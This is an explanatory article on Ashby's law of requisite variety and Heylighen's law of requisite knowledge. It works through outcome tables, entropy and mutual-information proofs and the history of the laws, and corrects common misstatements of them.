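# Ashby's law of requisite variety and the law of requisite knowledge: judging whether a controller has enough options and enough information

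## What the two laws say and the terms they use

The law of requisite variety and the law of requisite knowledge are principles of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. They describe what a controller needs to keep an outcome acceptable despite outside disturbances. A controller is anything that does this, such as a thermostat, a nervous system or a board of directors. The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby set out the law of requisite variety in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Under this law, a controller can hold outcomes steady only to the extent that its responses can vary to meet the disturbances it faces. Francis Heylighen, of the Free University of Brussels, added the law of requisite knowledge in *Principles of Systems and Cybernetics* (1992), which requires that the controller also know which of its available responses to select for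 a given disturbance.

A badly built thermostat shows why there are two laws. Suppose an installer gives a room a heater, a cooler and a switch that can run either one or neither, but forgets the thermometer. The room starts at 20 degrees. A cold draught takes off 4 degrees, strong sun adds 4, and on quiet days nothing happens. The heater adds 4 degrees and the cooler takes off 4. The room then ends at one of these temperatures:

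| | Heat | Cool | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold draught | 20 | 12 | 16 |
| Strong sun | 28 | 20 | 24 |
| Quiet day | 24 | 16 | 20 |

This device satisfies the law of requisite variety, because it has three responses for three kinds of day and every row of the table contains a 20. It fails the law of requisite knowledge, because nothing connects the draught with the heater or the sun with the cooler. If the three kinds of day are equally common and the switch moves at random, the room ends at 20 degrees a third of the time, as often as it would with everything unplugged. The room can also end at five different temperatures, compared with three when everything is unplugged, so the equipment makes things worse.

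A controller can also have enough information but too few options. A room with a good thermometer and a heater but no cooler still warms to 24 degrees on a sunny day, because the controller can detect the heat but can't remove it.

Ashby thought the first law obvious in simple cases. He gave the example of a press photographer with twenty subjects that differ in brightness and distance, who needs a camera with at least twenty settings to bring every negative to the same density and sharpness. He summarized the law as "variety can destroy variety". People often quote a stronger form, that a controller must have at least as much variety as whatever disturbs it. Heylighen and his colleague Cliff Joslyn reject that form as a general rule in *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a page on Principia Cybernetica Web. They point to a bacterium that can only raise or lower the rate of its random movements,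 yet finds food and escapes poisons in a complicated environment. This is a good counterexample to the stronger form, but it does not contradict Ashby's theorem, which covers cases where a change of disturbance demands a change of response. A bacterium can respond to many different poisons in the same way.

Under the second law, the simplest form of knowledge is a rule that pairs each disturbance with the action that will suppress it. Heylighen and Joslyn (2001), in *Cybernetics and Second-Order Cybernetics*, give the example of a thermostat, which pairs "temperature too low" with heating and "temperature high enough" with not heating. The pairing may lie in a machine's wiring, in genes or in learned connections between neurons, so a controller can "know" in this sense without having a mind. A controller without such a pairing has to try actions blindly, and Principia Cybernetica Web's *The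 Law of Requisite Knowledge* points out that the chance of hitting on the right one shrinks as the variety of disturbances grows. The two laws therefore conflict somewhat, since every added option makes the choice harder. Joslyn (1992), in *Law of Requisite Constraint*, concluded that a workable controller needs an intermediate amount of variety, enough to cover its disturbances but not so much that it can't avoid the wrong choices.

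### Disturbances, responses and outcomes

A disturbance (D) is anything that would push the outcome out of its acceptable range if the controller did nothing. For an aircraft's automatic pilot, Ashby listed gusts, passengers moving about and irregular thrust from the engines. D can also take the value "nothing happens", as on the quiet day in the table. A response (R) is the action the controller chooses from its available options. Ashby called the controller a "regulator", and several theorems still have that word in their names.

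The outcome (E) is what a disturbance and a response produce together, measured on the variables that matter, which Ashby called the essential variables. For the automatic pilot, these are yaw, pitch and roll. Some of their values are acceptable and the rest are not. If the people in the room will accept anything from 19 to 21 degrees, only one of the five temperatures in the table is acceptable. Ashby's example was a mouse that has met a cat. The mouse counts as having survived in many different postures and with one ear or two, but not if it is in four pieces. Ashby assumed that somebody or something outside the theory had already settled which outcomes are acceptable, so the laws can be used to judge whether a controller can reach its goal, but not whether the goal is good.

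The outcome table lists which outcome follows from each pairing of disturbance and response. It represents the facts that the controller cannot change, such as the power of the heater and the size of the room. Ashby presented the table as a game in which player D picks a row, player R sees that choice and picks a column, and the cell where they meet is the outcome. Because R always sees D's move before responding, the counting argument Ashby built on this game assumes that the controller has perfect information about the disturbance. Real controllers seldom have it, which is why the law of requisite knowledge is stated separately.

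### Variety and information in bits

Variety is the number of distinguishable states in a set. Ashby's first example is a string of twelve letters containing only a, b and c, which has a variety of three. The count depends on the observer. A semaphore with two arms that can each take eight positions has 64 combinations, but someone too far away to tell one arm from the other can distinguish only 36.

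The base-2 logarithm of the count, measured in bits, is usually easier to work with. Eight equally likely states are 3 bits, because three yes-or-no questions can pick out any one of them. A pack of 52 cards has 5.7 bits. When varieties are independent, their logarithms add. If a farmer can distinguish eight breeds of chick (3 bits) and his wife can distinguish the sexes (1 bit), together they can sort chicks into sixteen classes (4 bits).

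Counting states ignores how likely each one is. Entropy, written H(X), takes this into account by measuring the average uncertainty about X: H(X) = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each state and the sum runs over all states. Ashby calculated it for British traffic lights, which show four combinations for 25, 5, 25 and 5 seconds. If all four lasted equally long, a motorist arriving at a random moment would face 2 bits of uncertainty. Because two of them are brief, Ashby's figure is 1.63 bits. Entropy equals logarithmic variety when all states are equally likely and is lower otherwise.

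Two further quantities describe what a controller knows. Suppose a pumping station has eight equally likely faults, each with its own remedy, and over a year its operator uses all eight remedies equally often. The entropy of the responses, H(R), is 3 bits. Conditional entropy, H(R|D), is the uncertainty that remains about the response once the disturbance is known. (Ashby writes it as H with a subscript D.) If an alarm panel identifies the fault exactly and the operator always acts on it, the fault determines the remedy and H(R|D) is zero. If the panel shows only that the fault is one of two, and the operator tosses a coin between their remedies, 1 bit remains. If the panel is dead, the operator guesses among all eight remedies, and all 3 bits remain.

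Mutual information, I(R;D), is H(R) minus H(R|D). It measures, in bits, how much the response depends on the disturbance. For the three panels it is 3, 2 and 0 bits. For the thermostat without a thermometer it is also 0, however many heaters and coolers the installer adds. High mutual information does not guarantee good control. If an electrician crossed the wires so that every fault lit the wrong lamp, and the operator trusted the panel, I(R;D) would still be 3 bits but every remedy would be wrong.

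### Control as blocking variety

Disturbances come in great variety, and a controller's job is to stop that variety from reaching the variables that matter. An engineer building a telephone line has the opposite aim of getting every distinction made at one end to the other.

Ashby explained this with two water baths. A buyer choosing between them tests each for a day against similar disturbances and then compares the temperature records. The buyer can work out when heat or cold arrived from bath A's record but not from bath B's, which is why B is the better bath. Similarly, a person in a well air-conditioned room with the blinds drawn cannot tell what the weather is doing, and passengers with a good pilot cannot tell whether it is gusty outside.

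A bath's temperature can be a poor guide to the weather even when the heater regulates it badly, for example by switching on and off at random. Good regulation also requires the outcomes to vary less and to stay near the desired value, since a bath that stays at exactly 50 degrees all day is useless to someone who needs 37. Ashby asked for close limits that match the desired ones, but his law measures only how narrow the limits are. Anyone who applies it has to check separately that the limits are in the right place.

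A system can block variety passively or actively. Ashby's example of passive defence is the tortoise's shell, which reduces all kinds of blows and bites to a negligible disturbance of the tissues inside, without detecting or choosing anything. Bark, blubber and the human skull work in the same way. Heylighen and Joslyn call this buffering (K in their formulas), a reduction in the variety of outcomes without any change of response. Buffering can only damp fluctuations, so the walls of a house, however thick, cannot by themselves keep a room warmer than the average temperature outside.

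The fencer is at the other extreme, with no armour and only skill in parrying. A fencer has to watch the opponent closely, gather information in every way possible and meet each attack with a movement that fits it. If this succeeds, the fencer's blood volume stays normal, much as if there had been no duel. Active defence therefore needs a lot of information to reach the controller so that very little reaches the essential variables. Ashby used this point to explain why higher animals have sensitive skins and an urge to explore even though variety threatens them. They use the variety they take in through their senses to block the rest. Most real controllers combine the two defences, and the laws then apply to whatever variety the buffering lets through.

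### How the two laws developed

Ashby's 1956 book contains the counting argument, a second proof in terms of entropy, and a comparison with Claude Shannon's theorem on how much noise a correction channel can remove from a message. *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems* (Ashby, 1958) returns to that comparison and explains what it implies for systems too complex to regulate completely. *The Information Transfer Required in Regulatory Processes* (Conant, 1969) relates successful control to the mutual information between a controller and the system that opposes it, and distinguishes controllers that react to errors from those that react to causes. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) proves the good regulator theorem, which its title loosely summarizes.

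Arvid Aulin, writing as Aulin-Ahmavaara, extended Ashby's theory in 1979 to controllers arranged in levels, first in *Notes on Regulation and Control* and then in *The Law of Requisite Hierarchy*. Heylighen named the law of requisite knowledge in a 1992 paper and listed it with requisite variety among a small group of evolutionary principles. The Principia Cybernetica page on requisite knowledge, which Heylighen and Joslyn began in 1993 and revised in 2001, expresses a controller's ignorance as a conditional entropy. Their 2001 encyclopedia article includes both laws in one general account of control.

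It is debatable how new the law of requisite knowledge was. Heylighen and Joslyn credit Aulin with adding the term for ignorance to Ashby's inequality, and describe it as only implicit in Ashby's non-probabilistic version. That description fits Ashby's counting argument, but the entropy proof in his 1956 book already contains the term. Ashby also wrote there that a regulator's capacity cannot exceed its capacity as a channel of communication. Principia Cybernetica Web's dictionary entry *Law of Requisite Variety* gives as the first meaning of Ashby's law that the available information limits how much appropriate selection anyone can perform. Heylighen's contribution looks more like separating the two requirements than discovering the second. The separation is useful because a lack of options and a lack of information need different remedies. A room without a cooler needs one, but adding a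 cooler doesn't help if the room has no thermometer.

### Questions to ask about a controller

Someone judging a controller can ask these questions in order, whether the controller is a public agency, an AI agent or the people who supervise one.

1. What can disturb the outcome, which outcomes are acceptable, and how much of the disturbance does buffering absorb?
2. Does the controller have enough different responses for what is left?
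3. How far does its choice of response depend on the disturbance?
4. Can enough information about the disturbance reach it, and early enough for the response to work?
5. Is its knowledge correct, so that the response it selects is one that succeeds?
6. Where it falls short, can anyone add options, improve the information, increase the buffering or cut down the disturbances?

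## Counting a controller's options against the disturbances

Checking whether a controller has enough options means listing the disturbances and the responses, then working out the outcome of each pairing. Ashby set a small exercise that shows the method. A butler is expecting a dinner guest but doesn't know which of three people it will be. Mr. A would want sherry or wine, Mrs. B would accept only gin or brandy, and Mr. C would want sherry, brandy or red wine. The cellar contains whisky, gin and sherry.

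| | Whisky | Gin | Sherry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mr. A | no | no | yes |
| Mrs. B | no | yes | no |
| Mr. C | no | no | yes |

Every row contains a "yes", so the butler can please whoever comes, as long as he recognises the guest before pouring. Gin and sherry are enough for all three guests, and none of them wants the whisky.

### Setting up the table

The first step is to define the acceptable outcomes, because without them nobody can tell a disturbance from a harmless event. A cat has to keep dry and a fish has to keep wet, as Ashby put it, so rain threatens only the cat. An outcome may also have to meet several conditions. Ashby imagined a thermostat that should usually stay between 36 and 37 degrees and return to that range within a minute if something pushes it 10 degrees away. A cell in the thermostat's table of outcomes is acceptable only if it meets both conditions.

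It helps to choose as the outcome a variable that stays constant when control succeeds. For a searchlight following an aircraft, this is the angle between the beam and the aircraft, which should stay at zero while the beam's angle to the ground varies widely.

The disturbances form the rows of the table. When several things can go wrong together, each combination needs its own row. A cyclist faces traffic and gusts at the same time, so four kinds of traffic and three kinds of gust make twelve rows. For a railway signalman, one row is a pattern of trains arriving at different times and places, and one response is a pattern of signals and points.

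The responses form the columns. They should include only actions the controller can carry out, and doing nothing is one of them. Each cell holds the one outcome that follows from its row and column.

A theorem is unnecessary if the whole table can be completed. If every row contains an acceptable outcome, a controller that sees each disturbance in time can always succeed. If some row has none, the controller will fail whenever that disturbance occurs. But nobody can write out every cell for a hospital or a power grid. Ashby's theorem is useful for such systems because it sets a limit using little more than the number of rows and columns.

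### Ashby's three-by-three game

Ashby's smallest game has three disturbances, numbered 1 to 3, and three responses, α, β and γ. Player D picks a disturbance, then player R picks a response, and R wins if the outcome is *a*.

| | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

R can win every time by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. R could hold the outcome at *b* just as reliably by answering with α, γ and β, or at *c* by answering with γ, β and α. Ashby used this to connect resisting disturbances with steering. Because R can completely block D's influence on the outcome, anyone who gives R orders can choose which letter results.

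R needs to change columns to succeed. If R always chose α, D's choice of row would determine whether the outcome was *b*, *a* or *c*.

### The fewest outcomes a controller can leave

The three-by-three table is unusually easy for R because every row contains every letter. Ashby wanted a limit that would hold whatever letters were in the cells. He first excluded tables in which the same outcome appears twice in one column, which make the game too easy because R can use one response for two disturbances. In the remaining tables, R can keep the outcome the same only by changing its response whenever the disturbance changes.

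A formula can replace the table. In one of Ashby's exercises, the two players choose whole numbers R and D, and the outcome is R − 2D. To hold the outcome at 37, R must equal 37 + 2D, so each value of D requires a different value of R.

Ashby's main example has nine disturbances and three responses. The order of the rows makes no difference to the theorem, so rows that share a useful letter can stand together:

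| | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | m | k | a |
| 2 | k | e | f |
| 3 | f | f | k |
| 4 | h | h | m |
| 5 | l | n | h |
| 6 | j | d | d |
| 7 | a | p | j |
| 8 | b | b | b |
| 9 | c | q | c |

In this table, letters repeat along the rows but never down a column. The theorem is that if a table has r rows and c columns and no outcome repeats within a column, then at least r/c different outcomes will occur once D has used every row. The proof takes four steps.

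1. R has to settle on one response to each disturbance. This selects one cell in each row, or r cells in all.
2. Any particular outcome, such as *k*, appears at most once in each column, so it appears at most c times in the whole table.
3. That outcome can therefore be the selected one in at most c rows.
4. If the selected cells contain n different outcomes, those outcomes cover at most n × c rows. They have to cover all r rows, so n × c is at least r, and n is at least r/c.

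Ashby's proof goes down the table row by row. R can get outcome *k* in each of the first three rows by choosing a different column each time. By the fourth row R has used all three columns, so a second outcome must occur.

With nine rows and three columns, at least three outcomes will occur. In logarithms, division becomes subtraction, and the theorem takes its usual form:

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R)

Here V(D), V(R) and V(E) are the varieties of the disturbances, the responses and the outcomes, in bits. For the table above, V(D) is 3.17 bits and V(R) is 1.58 bits, so V(E) is at least 1.58 bits, or three outcomes. Doubling the number of responses lowers this minimum by one bit.

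By the same reasoning, if m outcomes are acceptable, each response can deal acceptably with at most m disturbances, so a controller facing r disturbances needs at least r/m responses. With nine disturbances, it needs at least nine responses if only one outcome is acceptable, five if two are and three if three are.

All of these figures are minimums, and R cannot reach them in every table. In Ashby's nine-row table, for example, R cannot get down to three outcomes. No two of rows 3, 5, 6, 8 and 9 share a letter, so these rows produce five different outcomes whatever R plays. R can keep the total to five by taking *k* in rows 1 to 3, *h* in rows 4 and 5, *j* in rows 6 and 7, *b* in row 8 and *c* in row 9.

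A controller can have as many responses as there are disturbances and still achieve nothing. Suppose the room from the thermostat example, which starts at 20 degrees, has no cooler and a heater that can add 1, 2 or 3 degrees. A cold draught still takes off 4 degrees and strong sun adds 4.

| | Add 1 | Add 2 | Add 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold draught | 17 | 18 | 19 |
| Strong sun | 25 | 26 | 27 |
| Quiet day | 21 | 22 | 23 |

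With three responses to three disturbances and no temperature repeated within a column, the theorem would allow a single outcome. But no temperature appears in more than one row either, so each disturbance leads to a different room temperature whichever response the controller chooses, and none of these temperatures can be 20.

Some writers mistake the limit for a guarantee. Ryan (2008), in *What is a Systems Approach?*, reverses the inequality, making the variety of outcomes no greater than V(D) − V(R), and infers that a controller with more options than there are disturbances counters them perfectly. If that were right, giving the heater a fourth setting would be enough to hold the room at one temperature. *On the history of Ludwig von Bertalanffy’s “General Systemology”* (2015), a history of systems theory, makes a similar error in stating that one system can control another "if, and only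 if" it has the higher variety. Higher variety doesn't guarantee control even under Ashby's strict condition, and when that condition fails, control is possible without it.

### When one response meets several disturbances

Another of Ashby's games, with five disturbances and four responses, breaks the condition. For each disturbance, these are the responses that lead to each outcome:

| Disturbance | Responses that give *a* | Responses that give *b* | Responses that give *d* |
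|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | γ, δ | α | β |
| 2 | α, γ | none | β, δ |
| 3 | β, γ, δ | none | α |
| 4 | γ | β, δ | α |
| 5 | β | γ | α, δ |

R can get *a* against all five disturbances with just two of its four responses. γ produces *a* against the first four disturbances, and β produces it against the fifth. If D never played 5, R could always play γ without looking at D's move.

To allow for this, let k be the greatest number of disturbances that a single response turns into the same outcome. Here k is 4, because γ produces *a* against four disturbances. An outcome can now appear up to k times in each of the outcome table's c columns, so it can be the selected one in up to k × c rows. The rest of the proof goes through unchanged, and the number of outcomes is at least r/(k × c). In bits, with K standing for the logarithm of k, the law becomes:

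V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

K is the buffering term. For the five-row table, the right-hand side is 2.32 − 2 − 2 = −1.68. Because this is below zero, the count doesn't limit how well R can regulate.

Insulation is a physical example of what K measures. Suppose a house faces twelve kinds of weather, and each would produce a different indoor temperature at any given heater setting. Holding one temperature then takes at least twelve settings. If better insulation divides the weather into three groups of four, with every kind in a group producing the same indoor temperature at a given setting, k is 4 and the minimum falls to three settings. The formula gives the minimum for the best case, because k is the largest number of repeats anywhere in the table. If only one heater setting benefits from the insulation, the house will need more than three.

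In the extreme case where one response works against every disturbance, the controller needs neither variety nor information. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) proves that a controller needs information about which of two equally likely challenges it faces if no fixed response succeeds more than half the time. This requirement disappears if a single response succeeds under both challenges.

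The popular rule that a controller needs at least as much variety as the system it controls omits K. Heylighen and Joslyn reject it as a general rule. On Principia Cybernetica Web, they derive it for the case where giving the same response to two disturbances would lead to different outcomes, and then add K. The site's dictionary still gives the rule without K as the second meaning of Ashby's law. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which argues that cybernetics should guide the design of AI agents, presents it as a theorem that complete control requires V(R) ≥ V(E), where E is the environment. Ashby's five-row table and his butler are both counterexamples to this claim.

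The rule becomes true if disturbances that can share a response are counted as one. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam (2025), in *A Formal Definition of Scale-Dependent Complexity*, do this by defining a system's environment as only those states that require different responses. Ryan uses the same convention. Each remaining disturbance then needs its own response, so there must be at least as many responses as disturbances. In the five-row table, γ deals with the first four disturbances, so they count as one, and there are two responses for two disturbances.

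The count is correct if one either keeps the full list of disturbances and subtracts K, or merges the list and leaves K out. The popular rule is wrong because it uses the full list without subtracting K. Merging is harder than it sounds because the disturbances don't fall into natural groups. In the five-row table, disturbance 3 can share γ with disturbance 4 or β with disturbance 5, but no response works for both 4 and 5. Merging therefore requires searching the table for the fewest groups such that a single response works for every member of each group. Ryan notes in a footnote that the law depends heavily on this way of counting, and that real applications are valid only if it fits the case.

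### Mistakes in what people count

The arithmetic is easy, so errors tend to come from what people put into the table. One error is to include differences that are irrelevant to the goal. *Design for Dynamic Fitness* (2026), which deals with urban water systems, notes that some of the variety in an environment is effectively noise relative to a given set of goals. Berrisford (2019), in *Ashby’s law of requisite variety*, gives the example of a thermostat whose pointer moves along a scale from 0 to 100 degrees. Redrawing the scale in Fahrenheit adds marks but no relevant variety, because the thermostat responds only to whether the room is above or below the set temperature. Similarly, managing a lake for its water level requires a different list of disturbances from managing it for its fish and plants.

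Berrisford counts only two states because the thermostat has only two actions, which is a risky way to decide. Counting only the differences a controller can act on will never show that it has too few options. A controller with a heater and no cooler would pass, with two actions for two states, but the room would still overheat in the sun. The choice of which disturbances to count should depend on which outcomes are acceptable, not on what the controller can do.

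A system's states are also easy to confuse with disturbances, but its starting state counts as a disturbance only when it affects which outcome a response will produce. Even then, many starting states may lead to the same outcome. A library with twenty rooms, each lit or dark, has more than a million states, or 20 bits of variety, yet a caretaker who wants every light off at closing time can pull one master switch whatever the starting state. *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems* (2025) instead presents the law as requiring the number of states in a regulator to match the number in the system, and Wang and colleagues likewise compare the sizes of two state spaces.

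Counting the controller's options raises a similar problem. Fischer (2019), in *Transcomputability, (Glanville’s corollary of) Ashby’s law of requisite variety and epistemic processes*, quotes Ashby's private journal on why he introduced variety: "I want something I can count." Fischer also reports that the cybernetician Ranulph Glanville noticed an ambiguity in the term. Ashby sometimes used "variety" for the states a system actually takes and sometimes for the states it could take in principle, and the two counts can differ widely. If an emergency manual describes forty procedures and the night shift can carry out six of them, the table for the night shift has six columns. Options that depend on cooperation may also be unavailable in practice. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam give the example of two people who can each move many objects but can't move a couch because they can't coordinate.

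If the boundary is badly drawn, a cell in the table can have more than one outcome. Ashby's example is an electrical machine whose supply voltage varies, so that the same disturbance and the same response lead to different results on different days. The table is missing a disturbance. Adding the voltage to D fixes this, so that three disturbances at two voltages become six rows. Ashby warned that this does not make the noise go away "magically". It shows what the controller has to cope with, and the controller may well need a more complicated rule. Other controllers can belong in D too. Berrisford mentions a child whose parents and teachers try to influence the child in different ways, and for the teachers, whatever the parents do is another disturbance.

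There are two ways to allow for tolerance. One is to treat 19, 20 and 21 degrees as three acceptable outcomes and divide the number of disturbances by three. The other is to merge them into one outcome called "comfortable", which will then repeat within columns, and allow for the repetition through K. Doing both is an easy mistake that counts the tolerance twice and makes the controller look better equipped than it is.

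The last mistake is to assume that a steady outcome is acceptable. In the five-row table, R can produce *d* every time by answering the first two disturbances with β and the other three with α, which keeps the variety of outcomes as low as possible. But if only *b* is acceptable, R has failed against all five disturbances. R would do better to aim for *b*, which it can get against disturbances 1, 4 and 5, even though the outcomes would then vary more.

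### Whether the law is a tautology

Ashby wrote that the law "owes nothing to experiment" and that no new device, circuit or chemical element could overturn it. The law concerns the ways of arranging letters in a rectangular table, and he compared it to the fact that four objects can form a square while three can't. Filling in the table requires experiments, but the limit then follows by arithmetic.

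Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, criticizes requisite variety as "a limited tautology" and denies that it is a generally applicable law. In his view, people who treat it as an empirical truth ignore a wide class of phenomena that contradict it, and may overlook options when they design controllers. He accepts it as one strategy among others for specific situations.

The two men disagree less than their wording suggests, since neither regards the law as an empirical discovery. Calling a theorem a tautology is also a weak objection on its own. Pythagoras's theorem follows from its premises too, and builders still rely on it. The notebook entry *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* can consistently describe the law as "a very simple theorem of information theory" with "truly profound consequences".

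The word "limited" is the stronger part of Dewhurst's criticism. The simple form of the law holds only where outcomes don't repeat within a column, and in practice they often do. An engineer who sees a house warm and cool with the weather, and concludes from the popular rule that the heating needs more settings, may never think of insulating the walls. Ashby's buffering term answers this criticism of the theorem, but it doesn't help people who know only the popular rule. An editor introducing a reprint of Ashby's *Variety, constraint, and the law of requisite variety* (1968) complained that many references to the law either have little connection with what Ashby wrote or distort it.

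People can also use the law in a way that makes it empty. They can explain any failure afterwards by saying that the controller lacked variety, and any success with few options by saying that the disturbances were not really distinct. The merging convention makes this especially tempting, because if the number of disturbances simply means the number of responses they require, the law reduces to the tautology that a controller needs as many responses as it needs. Analysts can guard against this by filling in the table, or at least estimating r, c and k, before they find out how the controller performs. If it then does better than the theorem allows, the mistake must be in the table rather than in the theorem, and looking for it may reveal buffering that nobody had noticed.

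The theorem can save a designer a lot of wasted effort. Suppose a chemical plant can develop forty faults, the control room has twelve possible actions, and no two faults lead to the same result under the same action. Across all forty faults, at least four different results will occur. If only one result is acceptable, each action can produce it for at most one fault, so at least twenty-eight faults will end badly. Better training, software or sensors can't reduce that number while the table stays as it is.

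Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam point out that comparing a system's options with the disturbances it faces can prove that the system is unable to match its environment, but can never prove that it does match. Forty actions for forty faults would remove the shortage of options, but the operators would still have to choose the right action for each fault.

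## Measuring whether the controller knows which option to choose

Heylighen and Joslyn represent the pairing as a mapping, f: D → R, from perceived disturbances to responses. Several disturbances can share a response, since Heylighen requires only that each class of disturbances have a matching class of adequate responses. A bacterium that moves at random, for example, needs only two rules: vary its movements less when its surroundings are favourable, and more when they are not.

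The word "perceived" in the definition covers two abilities. A controller has to tell disturbances apart, and it has to have a good rule for responding to them. A trainee at a pumping station who doesn't know what the lamps on a working alarm panel mean has to guess what to do, as does an experienced operator who knows every remedy but whose panel is dead.

A controller is unlikely to find a good rule by luck. Heylighen and Joslyn imagine a water animal that has to stay at the right temperature. It perceives three conditions (too hot, too cold, just right) and has three actions (go up to warmer water, go down to colder water, do nothing). Each condition can be paired with any action, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible mappings. The animal has to go down when it is too hot and up when it is too cold, but its action at the right temperature affects only how much energy it uses. By their count,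 3 of the 27 mappings keep it alive and the other 24 eventually kill it.

With c responses and r disturbances, there are c^r possible mappings. A fourth action would give the animal 64 mappings to search, and adding a fourth condition as well would give it 256. Heylighen and Joslyn point out that complex organisms have millions of possible perceptions and thousands of possible actions, which makes the number of mappings astronomical.

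### Trying actions blindly

As the variety of actions grows, a controller is less likely to pick the right one by chance, so Principia Cybernetica Web concludes that the controller also needs more knowledge to choose among them.

When a controller chooses at random, its chance of success is the share of its options that work. Adding an option that suits only a few disturbances lowers that chance on average, but adding a versatile one can raise it. Ashby's butler has whisky, gin and sherry in the cellar, and each of the three possible guests accepts only one of them. If he pours at random, he pleases the guest a third of the time. Adding brandy, which would suit both Mrs. B and Mr. C, raises his average chance to five in twelve, although he knows no more about who is coming.

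It also matters whether the controller gets a second attempt. A controller that tries its options without repeating any needs an average of 2.5 attempts to find the right one of four, and 20.5 to find the right one of forty. Heylighen's principle of selective variety applies to this kind of search, because it holds that the more configurations a system passes through, the more likely it is that at least one will be stable. Principia Cybernetica Web notes a tension between that principle and requisite knowledge. Much of the tension comes from the harm that mistakes can do. Extra options are useful to a controller that can fail a few times without serious harm, because one of them may work where the old ones didn't, but they are a hazard to an ignorant controller that has to be right the first time.

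Most complex controllers fall between blind trial and certainty. Heylighen and Joslyn call these controllers' actions "educated guesses", which are probably right but may need correcting through feedback. They measure this partial knowledge by the conditional entropy H(R|D). They take H(R|D) = 0 to mean complete knowledge and H(R|D) = H(R) to mean complete ignorance.

Treating H(R|D) = 0 as complete knowledge fails for a controller that always does the same thing. If a heater has rusted in the "on" position, its response is never uncertain, so H(R|D) and H(R) are both zero. The first value would imply complete knowledge, while the second would imply none. Mutual information avoids this contradiction, and a short proof gives the formula that connects it with outcomes.

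### An example with four disturbances

Suppose a conveyor belt carries boxes to a machine that should leave every label facing forward. Each box arrives D quarter turns clockwise from the correct position, where D is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3. The machine can turn the box back by R quarter turns, where R is also 0, 1, 2 or 3. The outcome is the number of clockwise quarter turns that remain, which is D − R modulo 4, meaning that four quarter turns count as none.

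| | Turn back 0 | Turn back 1 | Turn back 2 | Turn back 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives 0 off | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Arrives 1 off | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Arrives 2 off | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Arrives 3 off | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Only outcome 0 is acceptable. Every row contains a 0, so the machine has enough options. No outcome repeats within a column, so there is no buffering. The disturbances have an entropy of 2 bits, and how much of that entropy reaches the finished boxes depends on the information the machine has.

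### Deriving the formula

Ashby proved an entropy version of his law for disturbances that keep arriving over time. His proof makes no assumption about which variables cause which. In the notation used here, it goes as follows.

1. Start with tables in which no outcome repeats within a column. Anyone who knows the response and the outcome can then work back to the disturbance. So, for someone who knows the response, the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance: H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R).

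2. The joint uncertainty about the disturbance and the response is the same whichever of them one counts first: H(D) + H(R|D) = H(R) + H(D|R).

3. By step 1, replacing H(D|R) with H(E|R) can only keep the right-hand side the same or make it larger: H(D) + H(R|D) ≤ H(R) + H(E|R).

4. The new right-hand side is the joint entropy of the response and the outcome. A joint entropy never exceeds the sum of the separate entropies, so H(D) + H(R|D) ≤ H(R) + H(E).

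5. Moving H(R) to the other side gives H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R).

Buffering changes only the first step. If as many as k disturbances in a column lead to the same outcome, someone who knows the response and the outcome may still have k disturbances to choose between. That leaves at most K = log₂ k bits of uncertainty, so the condition becomes H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R) − K. With K carried through the other steps, the result is:

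H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R) − K

Heylighen and Joslyn express both laws with this inequality and draw three remedies from it: more buffering, a greater variety of actions, and less uncertainty about which action to choose.

### Why options alone do not count

The two terms that involve the response can be combined. As Girolami, Schmidt and Adesso (2015), in *Towards Quantum Cybernetics*, point out, H(R) − H(R|D) is the mutual information between the response and the disturbance. The inequality therefore becomes:

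H(E) ≥ H(D) − I(R;D) − K

H(R) no longer appears separately. A controller's options count only so far as its use of them depends on the disturbance. They still set a ceiling, because I(R;D) cannot exceed H(R), and H(R) cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of options. With four options, the machine can put at most 2 bits of knowledge to use. Buying it a fifth would raise the ceiling to 2.32 bits, but would not by itself add any knowledge. (Girolami and colleagues note that H(R|D) can be negative when the controller and the disturbance are entangled quantum systems, and they conjecture that a controller could exploit this.)

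The rusted heater now correctly scores zero on I(R;D), because its H(R) and H(R|D) are both zero. A heater that switches on and off at random also scores zero.

This form also shows that Heylighen and Joslyn's second remedy, increasing H(R), lowers the minimum if H(R|D) stays the same. But if the controller uses its new options at random, both terms rise by the same amount and the minimum doesn't change.

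*Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, by the physicists Touchette and Lloyd, derives a similar limit in a different way. It compares a controller that acts without observing a system's state (open-loop control) with one that observes the state first (closed-loop control), and proves that each bit of information the second controller gathers can remove at most one bit of entropy beyond what is possible without information. In the paper's simplest example, a system has two states, and the controller can either leave the state alone or flip it. Neither action reduces the entropy if the controller doesn't know the state, but a controller that does know it can remove all of the entropy by flipping a 1 and leaving a 0. The box machine is the same arrangement with four states.

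Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, also explain when a controller can do without information. Flipping or rotating is a one-to-one action, which rearranges the states without merging any. A many-to-one action merges several states into one, which lowers the entropy even when the controller has no information about the state. If the conveyor ran each box through a chute that forced it into the correct position, nobody would need to know how it had arrived. In Ashby's terms, the chute would supply 2 bits of buffering.

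### What different amounts of knowledge are worth

The table compares five versions of the box machine. All five face the same boxes and can make any of the four turns.

| Version | Boxes left straight | H(R) | I(R;D) | H(E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the exact position | 100% | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Sees only which pair the position is in | 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chooses the right turn 70% of the time | 70% | 2 | 0.64 | 1.36 |
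| Chooses a turn at random | 25% | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Never turns the box | 25% | 0 | 0 | 2 |

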